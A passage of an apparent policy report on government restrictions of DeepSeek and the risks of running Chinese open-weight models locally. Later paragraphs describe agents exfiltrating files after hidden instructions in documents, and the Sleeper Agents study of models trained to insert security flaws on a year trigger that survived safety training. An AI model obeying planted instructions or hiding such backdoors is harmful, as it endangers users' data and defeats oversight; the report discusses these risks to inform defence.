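| Italy | 30 January | Privacy regulator barred DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about data collection |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Ban in government agencies and critical infrastructure | Data transfer and leaks |
| Australia | 4 February | Removal from federal government devices | Unacceptable security risk |
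| South Korea | 15 February to 28 April | Suspension of new downloads | Breaches of privacy law |
| Germany | 27 June | Berlin's privacy commissioner asked Apple and Google to act against the app | Unlawful transfer of data to China |
| Czech Republic | 9 July | Ban in public administration | Possible Chinese state access to data |

Governments that acted against DeepSeek most often cited data transfer. DeepSeek stored users' conversations on servers in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to help the intelligence services. South Korea's privacy regulator also found that the company had passed the text of users' questions to a ByteDance affiliate without the users' consent. It allowed downloads to resume after DeepSeek changed its practices, which suggests that the regulator was enforcing privacy law rather than trying to keep out a Chinese competitor.

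Taiwan's cabinet also raised worries about censorship and biased answers. These concern the model itself, so they would remain even if the company stored its data elsewhere.

None of these governments cited the narrowing gap with American models as a reason for its measure. DeepSeek's sudden popularity clearly prompted them to act, because few foreign officials had used the app before R1. But the same worries about data apply to any foreign service. In the week of the DeepSeek shock, India's finance ministry told staff to avoid using ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office computers, to protect confidential documents.

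Measures that name DeepSeek do not by themselves cover Kimi, Qwen or GLM, although those services raise similar questions. A rule about where a service stores government data would last longer than a list of companies and would apply equally to American suppliers.

### Running Chinese weights locally

A government can avoid the data-transfer problem by running the weights on its own computers. Software multiplies the weights with a representation of the input to calculate the next token, and nothing in that calculation can contact a server in China. An operator can disconnect the computer from the internet to be certain.

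In January 2025, Vaishnaw said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. The Czech cyber agency's warning exempted open models that an organisation runs locally, without contact with DeepSeek's servers, if experts can inspect the code.

The protection depends on the rest of the system. Some models come with extra code, which can do anything that ordinary software can. An agent with access to email or the web could also send out confidential files, for example if someone had hidden instructions in a document it was reading. Such instructions worked far more often on DeepSeek's models than on American ones in CAISI's 2025 tests. An operator can reduce these risks by reviewing the code and limiting what the agent may do.

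Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against examples of the behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to find.

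Inspecting a model's weights does not solve the problem, because nobody can yet work out its full behaviour from those billions of numbers. Testing every trigger is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately, so their work shows only that such a flaw could survive, not that any Chinese developer has planted one.

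A model can have harmful flaws that nobody intended and that most buyers would not think to test for. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported tests it had run on the downloaded weights of DeepSeek's R1. R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary cases, but 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

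Political bias is also built into the weights. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Developers can reduce this bias with further training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics censored in China. But a developer can correct only the subjects it thinks to include, and a ministry would have to repeat the work for every new model.

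These risks matter more for some uses than for others. A Chinese model that sorts scanned forms on an isolated computer can do little damage, and staff can check its work. The same model would be a poor choice for writing security software or answering schoolchildren's questions about history.

Local copies of a model also don't guarantee access to the next version. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically. A government can limit that dependence by keeping its own data and tests separate from any one model, as Singapore has done.
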